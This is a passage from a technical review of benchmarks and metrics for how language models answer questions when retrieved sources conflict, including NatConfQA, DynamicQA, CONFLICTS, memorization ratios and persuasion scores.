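6. Where possible, the annotator also wrote a yes/no version of the question.

For claims without refuting evidence, the annotators followed the same steps except 3 and 5. The dataset has 269 questions with conflicting answers, 89 of them open questions, and 408 questions without conflicting answers. A language model suggested questions and answers, and the two annotators needed 52 hours in total, or less than five minutes per question.

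A third person checked 40 questions and found that 93% of the answers matched their evidence and 92% of the pairs labelled as conflicting did conflict. The check covered only the pairs the annotators had marked, so it couldn't detect conflicts they had missed.

Labelling pairs is useful because a question can have some answers that conflict and others that don't. Dogs, cats and ferrets are compatible answers to a question about which pets can test positive for the coronavirus, whereas "cats can transmit it to humans" and "cats cannot" are incompatible. A model that attaches a general warning to its whole response has not shown which answers are in dispute. Nachshoni and colleagues therefore measure conflict recall:

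conflict recall = labelled conflicts that the response presents as conflicts / all labelled conflicts

The overall score is the average across questions. A language model, o4-mini, does the judging.

### How eight models reported the conflicts

The researchers tested eight models in May 2025 with two prompts. In both, they asked for one concise sentence containing every distinct answer, and in the second they also asked the model to point out any conflicts. The table shows conflict recall in percent.

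| Model | Default prompt | Told to point out conflicts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 65.4 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 62.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 70.7 | 24.7 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 79.7 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6 | 64.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 | 59.3 | 9.0 |

The last four models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on average than the others, but DeepSeek-R1 had lower recall than DeepSeek-V3 with either prompt. The warning helped every model. GPT-4o gained far more from it than GPT-4 did on WikiContradict, perhaps because this prompt asks for every answer, while the WikiContradict prompt asked for a short answer.

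The automatic judge's scores with the default prompt may be too high. A person who judged responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored both models at 46.7%, compared with automatic scores of 67.8% and 61.8%. The person judged only about 30 responses per model and prompt, so part of the gap could be chance. With the warning, the person's scores were much closer to the automatic ones, at 73.4% for o3 and 80.0% for Gemini.

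Open questions with both conflicting and compatible answers were the hardest. Across the eight models, the warning raised average recall on them only from 46.0% to 53.3%, compared with 53.1% to 72.9% on open questions where all the answers conflicted and 54.5% to 71.3% on yes/no questions. A warning evidently makes models look for a disagreement but helps them much less to locate it.

On questions without conflicts, however, the warning lowered answer scores (F1) by up to 5.5 points for four models that had scored above 90 with the default prompt. These scores cover only the answers, so they don't measure how often a model reported a conflict that wasn't there. Such false reports could be a real problem, because Nachshoni and colleagues noticed while building the dataset that even the best models often made them.

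An annotator read 160 model responses to the default prompt and found errors in 80. In 42% of those 80, the model gave one answer and left out the others. In 17%, it replaced the conflicting answers with a more general one, for example by turning two estimates of global warming, 0.45°C and 0.8°C, into a range. In 13% it invented a reconciliation, and in 5% it didn't answer the question. The remaining 23% of errors have no published explanation.

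All of NatConfQA's questions come from annotators who had seen the evidence. ConfRAG, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, instead has 1,814 real questions. It has an average of 9.58 retrieved documents per question, compared with 5.6 passages for each NatConfQA question with a conflict. The gap is wider when measured in pairs of documents that could disagree, because nine or ten documents form 36 to 45 pairs, while five or six form 10 to 15.

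### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

Models learn from the web and Wikipedia, so disputes there can also end up in a model's memory. To study the effect, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into three kinds in *DYNAMICQA*. Static facts have one answer, temporal facts change over time, and disputable facts depend on a person's point of view.

DynamicQA uses edit histories to separate static, temporal and disputable facts. It takes its static and temporal questions from PopQA and counts how often editors changed the corresponding Wikidata entry. Facts with no edits count as static and facts with several as temporal. To find disputable facts, it searches articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for places where one editor changed a word and the next restored it, excluding anonymous edits to avoid vandalism. A language model then wrote a question for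 which the two words are competing answers. Human annotators checked the questions, but their agreement was only 0.44 (Krippendorff's alpha), which suggests that it's often hard to tell a dispute from a mistake.

The dataset has 2,500 static, 2,495 temporal and 694 disputable questions, each with two versions of a Wikipedia passage. For disputable facts, both versions come from the edit history. For static and temporal facts, the researchers created a synthetic second version by replacing the answer with a similar entity, much as Longpre and colleagues did. A temporal question therefore pairs a real answer with a false one, rather than an old answer with a new one, even though its subject is one where the answer might have changed.

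The table shows how often the passage persuaded a model, meaning that the model gave the passage's answer after reading it but not before.

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputable | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

All three models adopted new answers least often for temporal facts, the kind that RAG is largely meant to help with. Augenstein, a DynamicQA researcher, repeated the finding in 2026 that facts that change regularly are harder to update from a text than facts that never change.

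Disputable facts rank last on another measure, the coherent persuasion score. To compute it, the researchers sample ten answers without the passage and ten with it, then group the answers by meaning. The score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the groups sampled without the passage and those sampled with it. For Llama 2, the score was 6.9 for static facts, 6.6 for temporal ones and 5.6 for disputable ones. The two rankings can differ because this score measures how much the output changes, whether or not it moves towards the passage's answer.

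Marjanović and colleagues explain the results by conflict within the model's memory. If training texts gave several answers, a passage has more to compete with. However, their direct measure of such conflict gives this little support. Semantic entropy is

SE = −(1/V) × Σ log p(g)

where the sampled answers fall into V groups by meaning and p(g) is the probability of group g. It is higher when the model spreads its probability over answers with different meanings. Without a passage, Llama 2's semantic entropy was slightly lower for temporal facts than for static ones, and among temporal facts it had no correlation with the persuasion score. The number of edits had a correlation of −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. It was the best predictor for Llama 2, but for Mistral the popularity of the answer did about as well.

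A bigger problem is that, without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. In most cases, the passage therefore contradicted a wrong answer, and a model that switched to the passage's answer was often just gaining one it lacked. Edit counts are also only a rough measure of how often facts change, since an editor may be correcting an error or adding a second genre to a band's entry. The difference between static and temporal facts is large and appears in all three models, but it may partly reflect the kinds of questions that attract edits.

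Each disputable fact in DynamicQA is a choice between two words, but disputes over values or policy can seldom be reduced to such a choice. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses these disputes with 2,941 debatable questions, each with several partial answers, one for each point of view. It measures how fully a response covers these views and whether the response acknowledges that the question is debatable. The 12 models tested were generally good at recognizing a debate but varied considerably in how well they covered the views. Recognizing a debate may be the easier task, since the question alone often shows that it is debatable.

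### When both sides can be right

As with the search results in QACC, evidence for and against a claim may not be contradictory, because it may come from studies of different people, places or periods. Wan and colleagues give examples from ConflictingQA. Pages disagree on whether coral snakes live in Africa because Old World coral snakes do, while New World coral snakes live in the Americas. Florida panthers were close to extinction and then recovered, so a page's answer depends on its date. One page warns diabetics about the sweetener erythritol and another recommends a different sweetener, xylitol.

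NatConfQA should have fewer such cases, because a person confirmed each conflict, but it has some. One question is about the rate of ice loss in Antarctica, and its answers are a gain of 82 billion tonnes a year and a loss of 220 billion. The gain appears to be a NASA-led estimate for 2003 to 2008, and the loss matches an international estimate for 2012 to 2017. The dates explain only part of the gap, since other teams found a loss in the earlier period too. For Greenland, the answers are losses of "between 200 and 300" and "approximately 220" billion tonnes a year, which don't conflict.

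How much detail the annotator copied can determine whether two answers conflict. For example, one question without a conflict is about how much water vapour contributes to the greenhouse effect. The answers are 36% to 66% under clear skies and 66% to 85% when clouds are included. If the annotator had left out these conditions, the figures would appear to conflict.

Such cases affect the scores because a pair counts towards conflict recall only if the response clearly presents the two answers as conflicting. A model that correctly explained that the Antarctic estimates cover different years could lose credit, and an annotator might mistake the explanation for an invented reconciliation. Telling a correct explanation from an invented one requires checking the dates, populations and definitions in the passages. This is often possible with NatConfQA, which includes whole abstracts and paragraphs,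 but harder with ConflictingQA and GroupQA, which deliberately left out publication dates and web addresses.

In some real disagreements, the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours one answer, so a response that treats the sides as equal would mislead the reader. For example, NatConfQA has both "yes" and "no" as answers to whether greenhouse gases raise the Earth's temperature, and Naphade uses "Do vaccines cause autism?" to illustrate how GroupQA searches for both sides. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ConflictScore treats a dispute between credible sources the same as one that a conspiracy website started. In a first attempt to fix this, they had a model assess how trustworthy each document was before it revised its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

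## Deciding what counts as a correct answer when sources disagree

To score a response to conflicting sources, researchers need a rule for what a good response contains. Datasets use different rules, so the same response can get full marks under one and fail under another. The appropriate rule depends on why the sources disagree and what the person asking needs to know.

### Scoring the answers themselves

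The simplest rule to apply is to accept one gold answer, as QACC does. It rewards a model for working out which source is right, which is what most people want when they ask for a date or a name. However, it only works if somebody can establish the answer, and it ignores the rest of the response.

Cattan and colleagues use this rule for some questions in CONFLICTS, and count a response as correct if it includes the gold answer anywhere. One question is when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, and the gold answer is April 4, 2017. One retrieved page gives May 30, which is the day the season ended according to another page. A response stating that the season premiered on April 4 and "was released on May 30" therefore passes. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, are stricter and require the response to adopt the gold answer as its own conclusion. They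 would give no credit to "one page gives April 4 and another gives May 30", even though that is an honest report if nothing shows which page is better.

If graders accept any of several answers, researchers don't have to decide which source is right. This suits questions such as "Where is the Colosseum?", because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. It is too lenient for real contradictions, because a model that always repeated the first document's answer would get full marks without detecting that the second one disagreed.

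WikiContradict requires a model to give both answers without favoring either. This rule has the same advantage, and it also penalizes a model that gives one answer without mentioning the conflict. But it withholds full marks from a model that identifies the right answer and favors it.

NatConfQA labels which pairs of answers conflict, so it can also be used to test whether a model has located the disagreement. These labels take more work, however, and don't record why two answers conflict. An outdated figure and a minority medical opinion get the same label, although a reader would probably want the outdated figure left out and the minority opinion explained.

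### A different response for each cause

Cattan and colleagues therefore make the correct response depend on why the sources disagree. They distinguish five types and describe the expected behaviour for each, which is roughly how a person would normally respond.

| Type | Queries | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The *Titanic* set sail in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912" | Answer directly, without adding doubt or alternatives |
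| Complementary information | 115 | "CI" in police work means confidential informant or circle inspector | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Whether paracetamol is more effective than a placebo | Report the debate and summarize the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries have recognized same-sex marriage | Prefer the newest information, with older figures optional |
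| Misinformation | 5 | The *Prison Break* date | Disregard the wrong source and answer from reliable ones |

Answers are complementary if they differ but one person could reasonably agree with all of them. In the last three types, nobody could.

The 458 queries come from ConflictingQA (162), SituatedQA (146), QACC (55) and FreshQA (95), a set of questions about fast-changing facts. The queries have an average of 9.2 Google results each, and the researchers took the most relevant passage of up to 512 tokens from each page, so an annotator could face about 4,700 tokens for one query. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics independently chose a type for each query and discussed any disagreement, then a third expert reviewed the result. To save reading, the annotators also saw a short answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had drawn from each page, which they were told to treat only as a hint. Cattan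 and colleagues don't report how often the first two annotators agreed, which would be the best evidence of how clear the types are.

Only 228 queries have a single gold answer, so the simplest rule would cover half the dataset. The researchers count 297 queries (65%) as conflicts, but this includes the complementary ones, whose answers are compatible by definition. Without them, the total is 182, or 40%. Neither figure shows how common conflicts are in ordinary searches, because the researchers chose queries likely to produce them. Even so, they found only five cases of misinformation, which is too few to measure how well a model handles it. This may be because search engines demote unreliable pages.

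Cattan and colleagues also dropped 18 queries for which the search found nothing relevant. Mishra and colleagues, who use the same five types, kept such cases. In 128 of their 736 test examples, the correct response is to decline, because the documents don't support an answer.

Other researchers classify conflicts differently. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treat complementary facts as consistent, not as a kind of conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use six types of conflict in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They score responses to misinformation, changes over time and faulty reasoning against a correct answer. For different viewpoints, shared names and different levels of detail, they measure how evenly the response draws on its sources.

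Yang and colleagues also wrote rules for telling apart types of disagreement that are easy to confuse. For example, a disagreement is about time if every source was right at some point, and about misinformation if one of them never was. When one source is more specific than another, as with "April 1912" and "10th April 1912", they want the response to include both levels of detail and explain that the two are compatible. In CONFLICTS, by Cattan and colleagues, a direct answer is enough, but a response that makes the date seem uncertain fails.

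### Results with and without the cause

Cattan and colleagues first asked models to name the type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 65.3%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%.

They then had models answer the queries using the search results, and a language model judged whether each response showed the expected behaviour. With a plain prompt, 59.4% to 68.3% of responses did, depending on the model. Telling the model the true type raised this by an average of 24 points, and having it predict the type first raised it by 9. The table gives the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, the best model under the plain prompt.

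| Type | Plain prompt | Type predicted first | True type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

The whole benefit of predicting the conflict type comes from queries with conflicting opinions. With the prediction step, the model gave about 43 more good responses to these queries and about six fewer to queries without a conflict, where it sometimes expressed doubt for no reason. When it failed on conflicting opinions, it typically presented only one view or clearly favoured one.

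Across all the queries, the share of Gemma 3 27B's responses that showed the expected behaviour rose from 59.4% with the plain prompt to 87.6% when the prompt gave the true conflict type. Scoring against a single gold answer would have missed this improvement. On the 228 queries that have one, the model's responses included it 89.0% of the time with the plain prompt and 88.6% with the true type.

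The 24 points partly reflect the model seeing some of the grading criteria, though, and not just a better understanding of the sources. The prompt with the true type includes a description of that type, and the judge also uses a description of it.

### Smaller models that name the cause

A search system could use the conflict type on every query if identifying it were fast and took little compute. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 decision models on this task in October 2026. A decision model receives a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each in a single step, without writing text. The study used 52 CONFLICTS queries to choose settings and the other 406 for testing.

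| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 decision models | 50.0% to 67.0% | Free to $0.41 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 | 2.18 |

Ten of the 11 decision models matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, but eight were significantly less accurate than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers closed most of this gap by sending Gemini 3.8 Flash only the quarter of queries on which each decision model was least confident. Eight of the 11 combinations were then statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. With 406 queries, a combination could be a few points less accurate and still count as tied. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a small classifier passes its uncertain cases to a language model.

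Even the newer Gemini scores only a few points above the best 2025 result, and giving it more time to reason lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 66.7%. More reasoning normally helps on hard questions that have clear answers, so some of the remaining errors may come from unclear labels.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the single question about the type with five yes/no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct at once. Accuracy fell for all 11 models. Jev 1.13 classified 89 of the 102 queries with conflicting opinions as complementary. On the 52 queries used to choose settings, it had judged the answers compatible almost as readily for conflicting opinions as for complementary information. Asking whether the topic was contested separated the two types well. This also suggests that annotators may have relied partly on how controversial a subject sounds, even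 though the definition depends on whether the answers are compatible.

Khatri and colleagues also repeated the test of expected behaviour with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the problem looked much smaller. With a plain prompt, 87.9% of responses showed the expected behaviour, compared with 65.7% in the original study. Giving the model the true conflict type added 7.4 points, compared with 22.3 for the same model originally. On conflicting opinions, 82.4% of responses passed with the plain prompt, compared with 36.2% for the reasoning version of the model in 2025.

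Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but with different instructions and examples, and both judges had agreed with people about 90% of the time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the true type still helped, but predicted types no longer did. The scores evidently depend heavily on how a judge interprets "neutrally". Neither study gave its judge the search results, which is a serious limitation because a judge can't reliably detect a missing viewpoint without them.

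### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

All of these rules assume that annotators can settle on one set of labels for each question. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this assumption for natural language inference. They asked 50 people to rate each of 500 sentence pairs, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first one was. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

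If the disagreements were only carelessness, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. To test this, the researchers fitted a single bell curve to most of the ratings, then a mixture that could use several curves, and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20%, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-back ratings better. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force, and averaging such ratings can give a value that hardly anyone chose.

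Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose scoring a model against the full distribution of human judgements, for instance by cross-entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) × log q(k)

where p(k) is the share of annotators who chose label k and q(k) is the probability the model gave it. Lower is better. Suppose 60% of annotators consider a query a conflict of opinions and 40% consider it complementary. A model that gives the two types probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.67, and one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 scores 1.23. With a single gold label, both models would simply be correct.

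Decision models already return the probabilities this requires, but collecting enough human judgements is difficult. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used sentences of at most 20 words, whereas assigning fifty annotators to every CONFLICTS query would require 22,900 judgements, each made after reading a set of search results.

A label distribution also doesn't show why people disagree, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), the same distribution can arise because everyone is unsure or because people are confident in different readings of the text. A good response would express doubt in the first case and explain the readings in the second. The distribution doesn't show whether the minority is right, either. If most annotators shared a misconception, a model would get the best score by giving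 the wrong answer a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it.

Full articles reduced disagreement on the question about Toyota's arrival, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement increased with context. When they showed people the same comparison as single words, sentences or a whole paragraph, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 and then 0.56. This evidence is only preliminary, because longer texts are more tiring to judge. The two findings are compatible, since the Toyota snippets left out which event each date referred to, while a paragraph gives readers more to interpret differently.

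### Three responses under six rules

Three questions from CONFLICTS show how much the rules can differ. The first two responses are shortened from ones Cattan and colleagues published, and the third is invented.

- **Space station.** Asked how many people have been on the International Space Station, a model gives 279 as of March 2024 and adds that an older count, from May 2022, was 258.
- **Hot dog.** Asked where the hot dog originated, a model answers only that the Chicago-style hot dog originated in Chicago in the 1930s. According to another retrieved page, Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the original sausage.
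- **Fasting.** Asked whether fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes, a model answers that it can reduce the insulin some of them need, but that others should avoid it.

| Rule | Space station | Hot dog | Fasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gold answer | Correct if it is 279 | Correct if it is Chicago | Matches neither "yes" nor "no" |
| Any accepted answer | Correct | Correct if Chicago is on the list | Matches neither |
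| Both answers, no preference | Partially correct, as it prefers 279 | Partially correct, as it gives one answer | Probably incorrect, as it accepts both sides |
| All answers and conflicting pairs | Full marks if the annotator kept the dates | Misses the conflict between Frankfurt and Vienna | Misses the conflict, if the annotator marked one |
| Behaviour by cause | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect for conflicting opinions, correct for complementary information |
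| Distribution over annotators | High if most call it outdated | Low if most call it a conflict of opinions | 0.4 if 40% call it complementary |

The last row extends Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's idea from labels to responses. Each response is scored by the share of annotators whose chosen type would make it correct.

The rule that forbids a preference gives the least sensible result for the space station. Both figures are true for their dates, so a reader gains nothing from a response that treats them as contradictory. Cattan and colleagues published a response that treated 258 and another source's "over 260" this way, and marked it as a failure.

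The hot dog question is harder to judge because it is worded "Where did the style hot dog originated?" It looks like one of the 105 queries from the part of SituatedQA in which a program had deleted place names. The original question was probably about the Chicago-style hot dog, and if so, the response marked as incorrect is correct. As the question stands, its sources disagree about the origin (Frankfurt or Vienna) and also include a compatible fact about a later variety, so it needs labels for pairs of answers rather than a single type.

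Cattan and colleagues classify the answers about fasting and diabetes as a conflict of opinions or research. One source reports that small studies found weight loss and lower insulin requirements, another advises people with diabetes against the diet, and a third calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. A doctor could accept all three by thinking that fasting helps some patients but is too risky to recommend to everyone. The answers would then be complementary under the researchers' own test. They do classify answers about whether public transport is faster than driving in cities as complementary. One source favours buses with their own lanes and another favours driving, but the answers are compatible because the faster option depends on the city, just as the answer about fasting depends on the patient.

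### False balance

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when there is a clear consensus or the evidence favours one side. This is mainly a problem for questions of fact, since opinions have no objectively correct answer. The category of conflicting opinions or research outcomes includes both kinds of question and requires a neutral summary for each. A neutral summary is sensible when the question is whether unlimited vacation is good for employees, but when it is whether a drug works better than a placebo, the summary could give a small, weak study the same weight as a large trial.

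Cattan and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking for the "authoritative perspectives" in the sources, which excludes cranks but requires someone to decide which sources are authoritative.

Another approach is to measure how lopsided the evidence is. Of the documents that support or contradict a claim in a response, Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore can give the share that contradict it. An even split scores 0.5, and a claim with nine documents for it and one against scores 0.1. But counting documents can mislead. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. After receiving feedback about conflicts in its sources, it changed its answer because several documents that looked authoritative described chewing itself as illegal.

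The balance score of Yang and colleagues has a related weakness. It estimates how much each document contributed to a response and is best when all contributed equally. If nine of ten documents agree, equal use gives the majority view most of the space, which avoids one kind of false balance. But nine copies of a press release would count as nine documents, and a response that rightly relied on one thorough review would score badly. The prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) is more sensible in this respect. It states that the documents may lean to one side and instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence for each side, regardless of the documents' length or tone.

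Models may not be very prone to false balance on well-established science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that when users expressed scepticism, none of three models moved towards false balance, and the Llama model used language asserting a consensus almost three times as often. Training models on a rule that always rewards balance could still do harm.

### Authority, changing answers and unclear types

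Choosing one answer has the opposite problem, because it makes the annotator the authority. Cattan and colleagues' instructions to models use a page naming Tel Aviv as the capital of Israel as their example of misinformation, and give Jerusalem as the correct answer. Israel regards Jerusalem as its capital and has its government there, but most countries don't recognize it as the capital and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. Few of them call Tel Aviv the capital either, so the page may well be wrong. But treating the page as misinformation also means that a good response gives one answer and can leave out the dispute over Jerusalem's status.

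CONFLICTS relies on annotators' judgment, but it helps that three people examined each query and that the annotators gave a reason for their choice. The other rules rely on judgment too, because an annotator who lists the acceptable answers also decides which ones to leave out.

A model can also choose an answer and tell the user about the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, argue that a model should point out when a document contradicts its own knowledge, correct the error and say where each piece of information came from. For *Prison Break*, a response could give April 4 and add that one page has the wrong date. In CONFLICTS, the model should ignore that page, which makes the answer shorter but less helpful to someone who has already read the page. When Luo and colleagues gave five current models multiple-choice questions with a false document,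 only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user.

Gold answers also go out of date. New crews have visited the space station since March 2024, so a model that gave today's total would not match the gold answer of 279. Liu and colleagues checked 50 cases in which ConflictScore disagreed with the labels in older datasets, and attributed 28 to labels that were wrong or outdated. Storing the documents with the question helps, because the task is then to find the best answer in those documents. Putting the date in the gold answer also helps, because "279 as of March 2024" stays true.

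Models may not use the dates, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date from the search results, no model became significantly better or worse at naming the type of conflict. The models apparently recognize old pages by phrases such as "former" or "as of", so an old page without such phrases could mislead them.

The boundary between complementary and conflicting answers is often subtle, as Cattan and colleagues acknowledge, and this may be the hardest problem to fix. Mishra and colleagues report that people choosing among the five types agreed 94.8% of the time in one review and 83.5% in another. At the lower rate, two careful people choose different types for about one query in six, and a model can match at most one of them on those queries.

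Annotators can agree on a single label through discussion, but this doesn't make the query any clearer. For queries they first disagreed on, a dataset could keep both types and accept either behaviour. The response about fasting would then pass, and a model would fail only if it did something neither annotator considered right, such as answering "yes" without mentioning the risks.

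## What the memorization ratio and the natural-conflict scores each measure

The memorization ratio requires an original answer and a substitute. Two Wikipedia passages that disagree about how many monks know the Chartreuse recipe have neither, because nobody replaced an answer in them. A researcher could still compute the ratio by asking the model the question closed-book, then treating its answer as the original and the opposing passage's answer as the substitute. This works only if the model has memorized exactly one of the two answers.

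### Applying the ratio to real passages

Hou and colleagues' closed-book results for WikiContradict suggest how often that happens. On 48 questions, GPT-4 gave both accepted answers once, gave or preferred a single accepted answer 28 times, and was wrong 19 times, mostly because it matched neither answer. For Mistral 7B, the totals were 2, 16 and 30. The ratio would have to leave out at least 20 of GPT-4's questions and 32 of Mistral's, because a model that remembers neither answer has no memory to conflict with the passages, and one that remembers both could give either answer from memory.

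Even the figure of 28 is probably too high, because about half of WikiContradict's questions are yes-or-no questions, and a model that has memorized nothing will match one side of those by guessing.

A model that remembers exactly one side may still name that side only because more of the passages support it. Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages on each side. On PopQA, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 30.0% when one in three passages supported its remembered answer and 86.2% when two in three did. GPT-4's ratio rose from 50.3% to 91.0%. Nobody controls this balance in real search results, so the ratio would depend heavily on which passages the search system found.

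It is also unclear what a good ratio would be when two credible passages disagree. In a synthetic test, researchers usually want the model to follow the passage, so the ideal ratio is 0. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made this expectation explicit by presenting the altered passage as a statement by someone called Bob and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The ratio for GPT-3.5 fell from 35.2% to 11.0%, presumably because what Bob thinks depends only on the passage. But a model can't follow both of two equally credible passages about the monks, and asking what each author thinks would only restate the disagreement. A ratio of 0.5 isn't ideal either, since a model can reach it by picking a side at random.

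### Two models with the same ratio

This example shows what the memorization ratio does not measure. Suppose three models each answer 60 questions about real contradictions, and each remembers exactly one side of every contradiction. The last column applies WikiContradict's rule that a response must report both answers and favour neither.

| | Remembered side only | Other side only | Reports the disagreement | Ratio | Correct under the rule |
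|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 / 60 = 0.50 | 0% |
| Model Y | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 / 10 = 0.50 | 83% |
| Model Z | 8 | 2 | 50 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 | 83% |

The memorization ratio measures which source prevails when a model gives only one answer, while the rule measures how well the model handles the disagreement. Neither result can be inferred from the other. X and Y have the same ratio, but X never mentions a disagreement and Y nearly always does. Y and Z mention disagreements equally often but have different ratios.

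The ratio also becomes less reliable as a model gets better at reporting disagreements. Y's ratio is based on ten responses, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, compared with 0.38 to 0.62 for X. A model that reported every disagreement would have no ratio, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

These figures assume that the program counts a response only if it matches one answer exactly, so Y's 50 reports fall under "other". Many researchers instead look for the answer anywhere in the response, and each of the 50 reports contains both answers. The result then depends on how someone wrote the program:

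- If it counts both answers, Y has 55 matches for each side and a ratio of 55 / 110, which is still 0.50. Z's ratio falls from 0.80 to 58 / 110, or 0.53.
- If it looks for the remembered answer first and stops when it finds it, Y's ratio is 55 / 60, or 0.92.
- If it looks for the other answer first, Y's ratio is 5 / 60, or 0.08.

A program that searches only the first few words would mostly record which answer the model happened to mention first.

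Looser matching is still necessary for models that answer in sentences. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 altered passages with a plain prompt, 59.0% of its responses contained the substitute answer, but only 6.2% consisted of that answer alone. Looser matching was reasonable in their test because the passage contained only the substitute, so the model had little reason to mention both answers. When a model is given two contradictory passages, however, a good response should mention both answers.

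Xie and colleagues used multiple choice, which avoids the matching problem, but none of their options lets a model report that two sources disagree. Model Y would have to choose "uncertain", which the ratio excludes, or choose one source's answer and look like model X.

### How far a text shifts the answer

A passage can affect a model without changing its answer. Longpre and colleagues compared T5's confidence before and after they swapped a name. On test questions with familiar answers, T5 was less confident after the swap in 62% of the cases where it still gave the original answer. The memorization ratio counts all of these cases as answers from memory.

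Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measure changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. Their persuasion score is for one text c and one question q:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The term p(a | q) is the probability of an answer without the text, and p(a | c, q) is its probability with the text. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A score of 0 means the text did not change the answer probabilities.

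Suppose a model gives "three monks" a probability of 90% and "two monks" 10%. A passage stating that two monks know the recipe changes these to 60% and 40%. The most likely answer is still "three", so the memorization ratio does not change, but the persuasion score is 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9), or 0.31 nats.

The susceptibility score belongs to a question about a particular person, place or thing. It is the average persuasion score over many texts, weighted by how likely each text is:

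susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

This equals the mutual information between the texts and the answers, which is how much knowing which text the model read reduces uncertainty about its answer.

Researchers can also calculate a memorization ratio for a single question by trying many contradictory texts and counting how often the model keeps its original answer. But a ratio near 0 can occur whether the model strongly favored its original answer or barely favored it. If a passage raises the probability of "two monks" to 95%, the model changes its answer whether it started with 90% for "three" or 51%. The persuasion score is 1.99 nats in the first case and 0.51 in the second. Du and colleagues found that questions with low ratios had both high and low susceptibility scores, while those with high ratios tended to have low scores.

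They tested Pythia models on 122 relations, such as a country's official language, using 50 real and 50 invented names for each relation and 600 sentences made from templates. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and on 61 with yes/no questions. This fits the idea that context changes a model's answers less when the model has more stored knowledge about the subject, but many relations did not show the effect.

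The scores are also hard to interpret. Sentences that got the model to adopt their answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others for only 59% of the relations on open questions and 34% on yes/no questions. Adding "not" to a sentence often changed its score significantly, but not in a consistent direction. Du and colleagues suspect that on yes/no questions the word makes the model more likely to answer "no", whatever the sentence means.

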